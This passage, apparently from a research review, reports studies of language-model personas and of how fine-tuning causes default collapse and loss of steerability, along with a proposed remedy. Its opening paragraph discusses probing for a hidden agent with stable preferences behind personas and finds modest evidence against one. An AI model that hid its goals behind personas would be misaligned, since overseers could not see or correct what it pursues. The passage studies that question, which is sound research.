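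Although the researchers had trained the probe only on the Assistant, it still worked on the evil character. It rated harmless tasks above harmful ones under the Assistant and did the reverse under the evil character. The personas therefore seem to represent their preferences in partly the same way, even though the preferences themselves differ. If a single agent were behind all the personas, probes trained on several of them might have detected preferences that stayed constant across personas. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of such preferences. This is modest evidence against a hidden agent, since a linear probe could miss its preferences and the tasks may not have involved them.

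### Default collapse and the loss of steerability

If a tuned model can still play any character, it should be able to argue for views that it doesn't express by default. Dierking and colleagues tested how far this is true. They distinguish default collapse, in which a model's answers to neutral questions concentrate on one perspective, from a loss of steerability, in which it can no longer take another perspective when told to. A model whose defaults have collapsed could still be steerable.

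Their questions describe everyday decisions with two reasonable options that differ on one of six value dimensions, such as whether to favour the individual or the group. For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of each model (GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4) towards each side. They left questions about work and family out of the training to see whether the effects would spread to new topics.

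With supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on nearly all the test questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Their ability to take the other side when instructed declined more gradually. Both effects carried over to the topics of work and family, and also occurred with DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback. The models lost more steerability when the KL penalty was weaker, as one would expect from the formula for reward training.

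A model might fail to take the other side because it can't identify which answer belongs to that side, or because it can identify the answer but doesn't give it. To separate these cases, Dierking and colleagues described one side and asked the model which answer expressed it. They counted a question as recognised only if the model was right for both sides. Recognition fell at nearly the same rate as steerability, and when a model failed to follow an instruction, it usually also failed to recognise the answer.

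The scores suggest that the final Llama models may have acquired a strong habit of choosing the trained answer without losing the information needed to recognise the other, although this looks like a loss of knowledge. A model that guessed at random would be right for both sides about 25% of the time. The final Llama models scored close to zero, as would a model that always picked the trained answer.

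Some models that no longer chose the other side's answer could still argue for it in their own words, although they lost this ability too with more training. After a little extra training on recognition questions alone, the final Llama models' recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90% on new questions, while the models mostly kept their trained default. The suppressed view was therefore still easy to recover. However, the recognition questions and the steering instructions had similar wording, so some of the recovery may be transfer between two closely related tasks.

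Released models show a milder version of this problem, although developers don't normally train them on one side of a single value question. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) compared base and tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama on tasks that require adapting to new information, such as predicting a person's survey answers from their earlier answers. The tuned models were less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in only 7. On ordinary tests of ability with examples in the prompt, they did worse in 2 of 24 comparisons.

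The chat format doesn't explain this loss, because the researchers tried the tuned models with both plain and chat-style prompts and used whichever worked better. Overconfidence may explain much of it. On answers to the World Values Survey, the tuned Gemma model was only slightly less accurate than the base model (40.4% against 42.1%), but its prediction error was much higher (4.10 against 1.50) because it put far too little probability on many of the answers people gave.

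Sorensen and colleagues suggest that post-training may create priors that are hard to override. Suppose that each example in a prompt favours a certain perspective by 3 to 1. One example is enough to raise that perspective's probability from 0.3 to above 0.5, but if post-training has lowered the starting probability to 0.001, it takes seven. The model could be updating correctly and still seem unresponsive to a user who supplies three examples.

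Some loss of steerability may be avoidable. Sorensen and colleagues trained the base models on a wide range of tasks in which many answers are valid, with several examples from the same source in each prompt. On five kinds of multiple-choice task from sources not used in training, the trained models matched or beat their base models' accuracy in 13 of 15 comparisons.

Dierking and colleagues propose a remedy for default collapse in which the developer chooses a target share, q(s), for each perspective s. Training then adds a penalty for departing from those shares, and the best achievable result is

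share(s) ∝ p(s)^(1 − α) × q(s)^α

Here p(s) is the share that the perspective would have after ordinary reward training, and α lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the strength of the new penalty. If ordinary training would give two perspectives 95% and 5%, and the target is an even split, then α = 0.5 gives them about 81% and 19%. The relative probabilities of the responses within each perspective stay the same, so the correction changes only how often each view appears. In a preliminary test on a Llama 3 model, a practical version of the method moved the mix of views closer to the target. The researchers have not yet tested whether it also preserves steerability.
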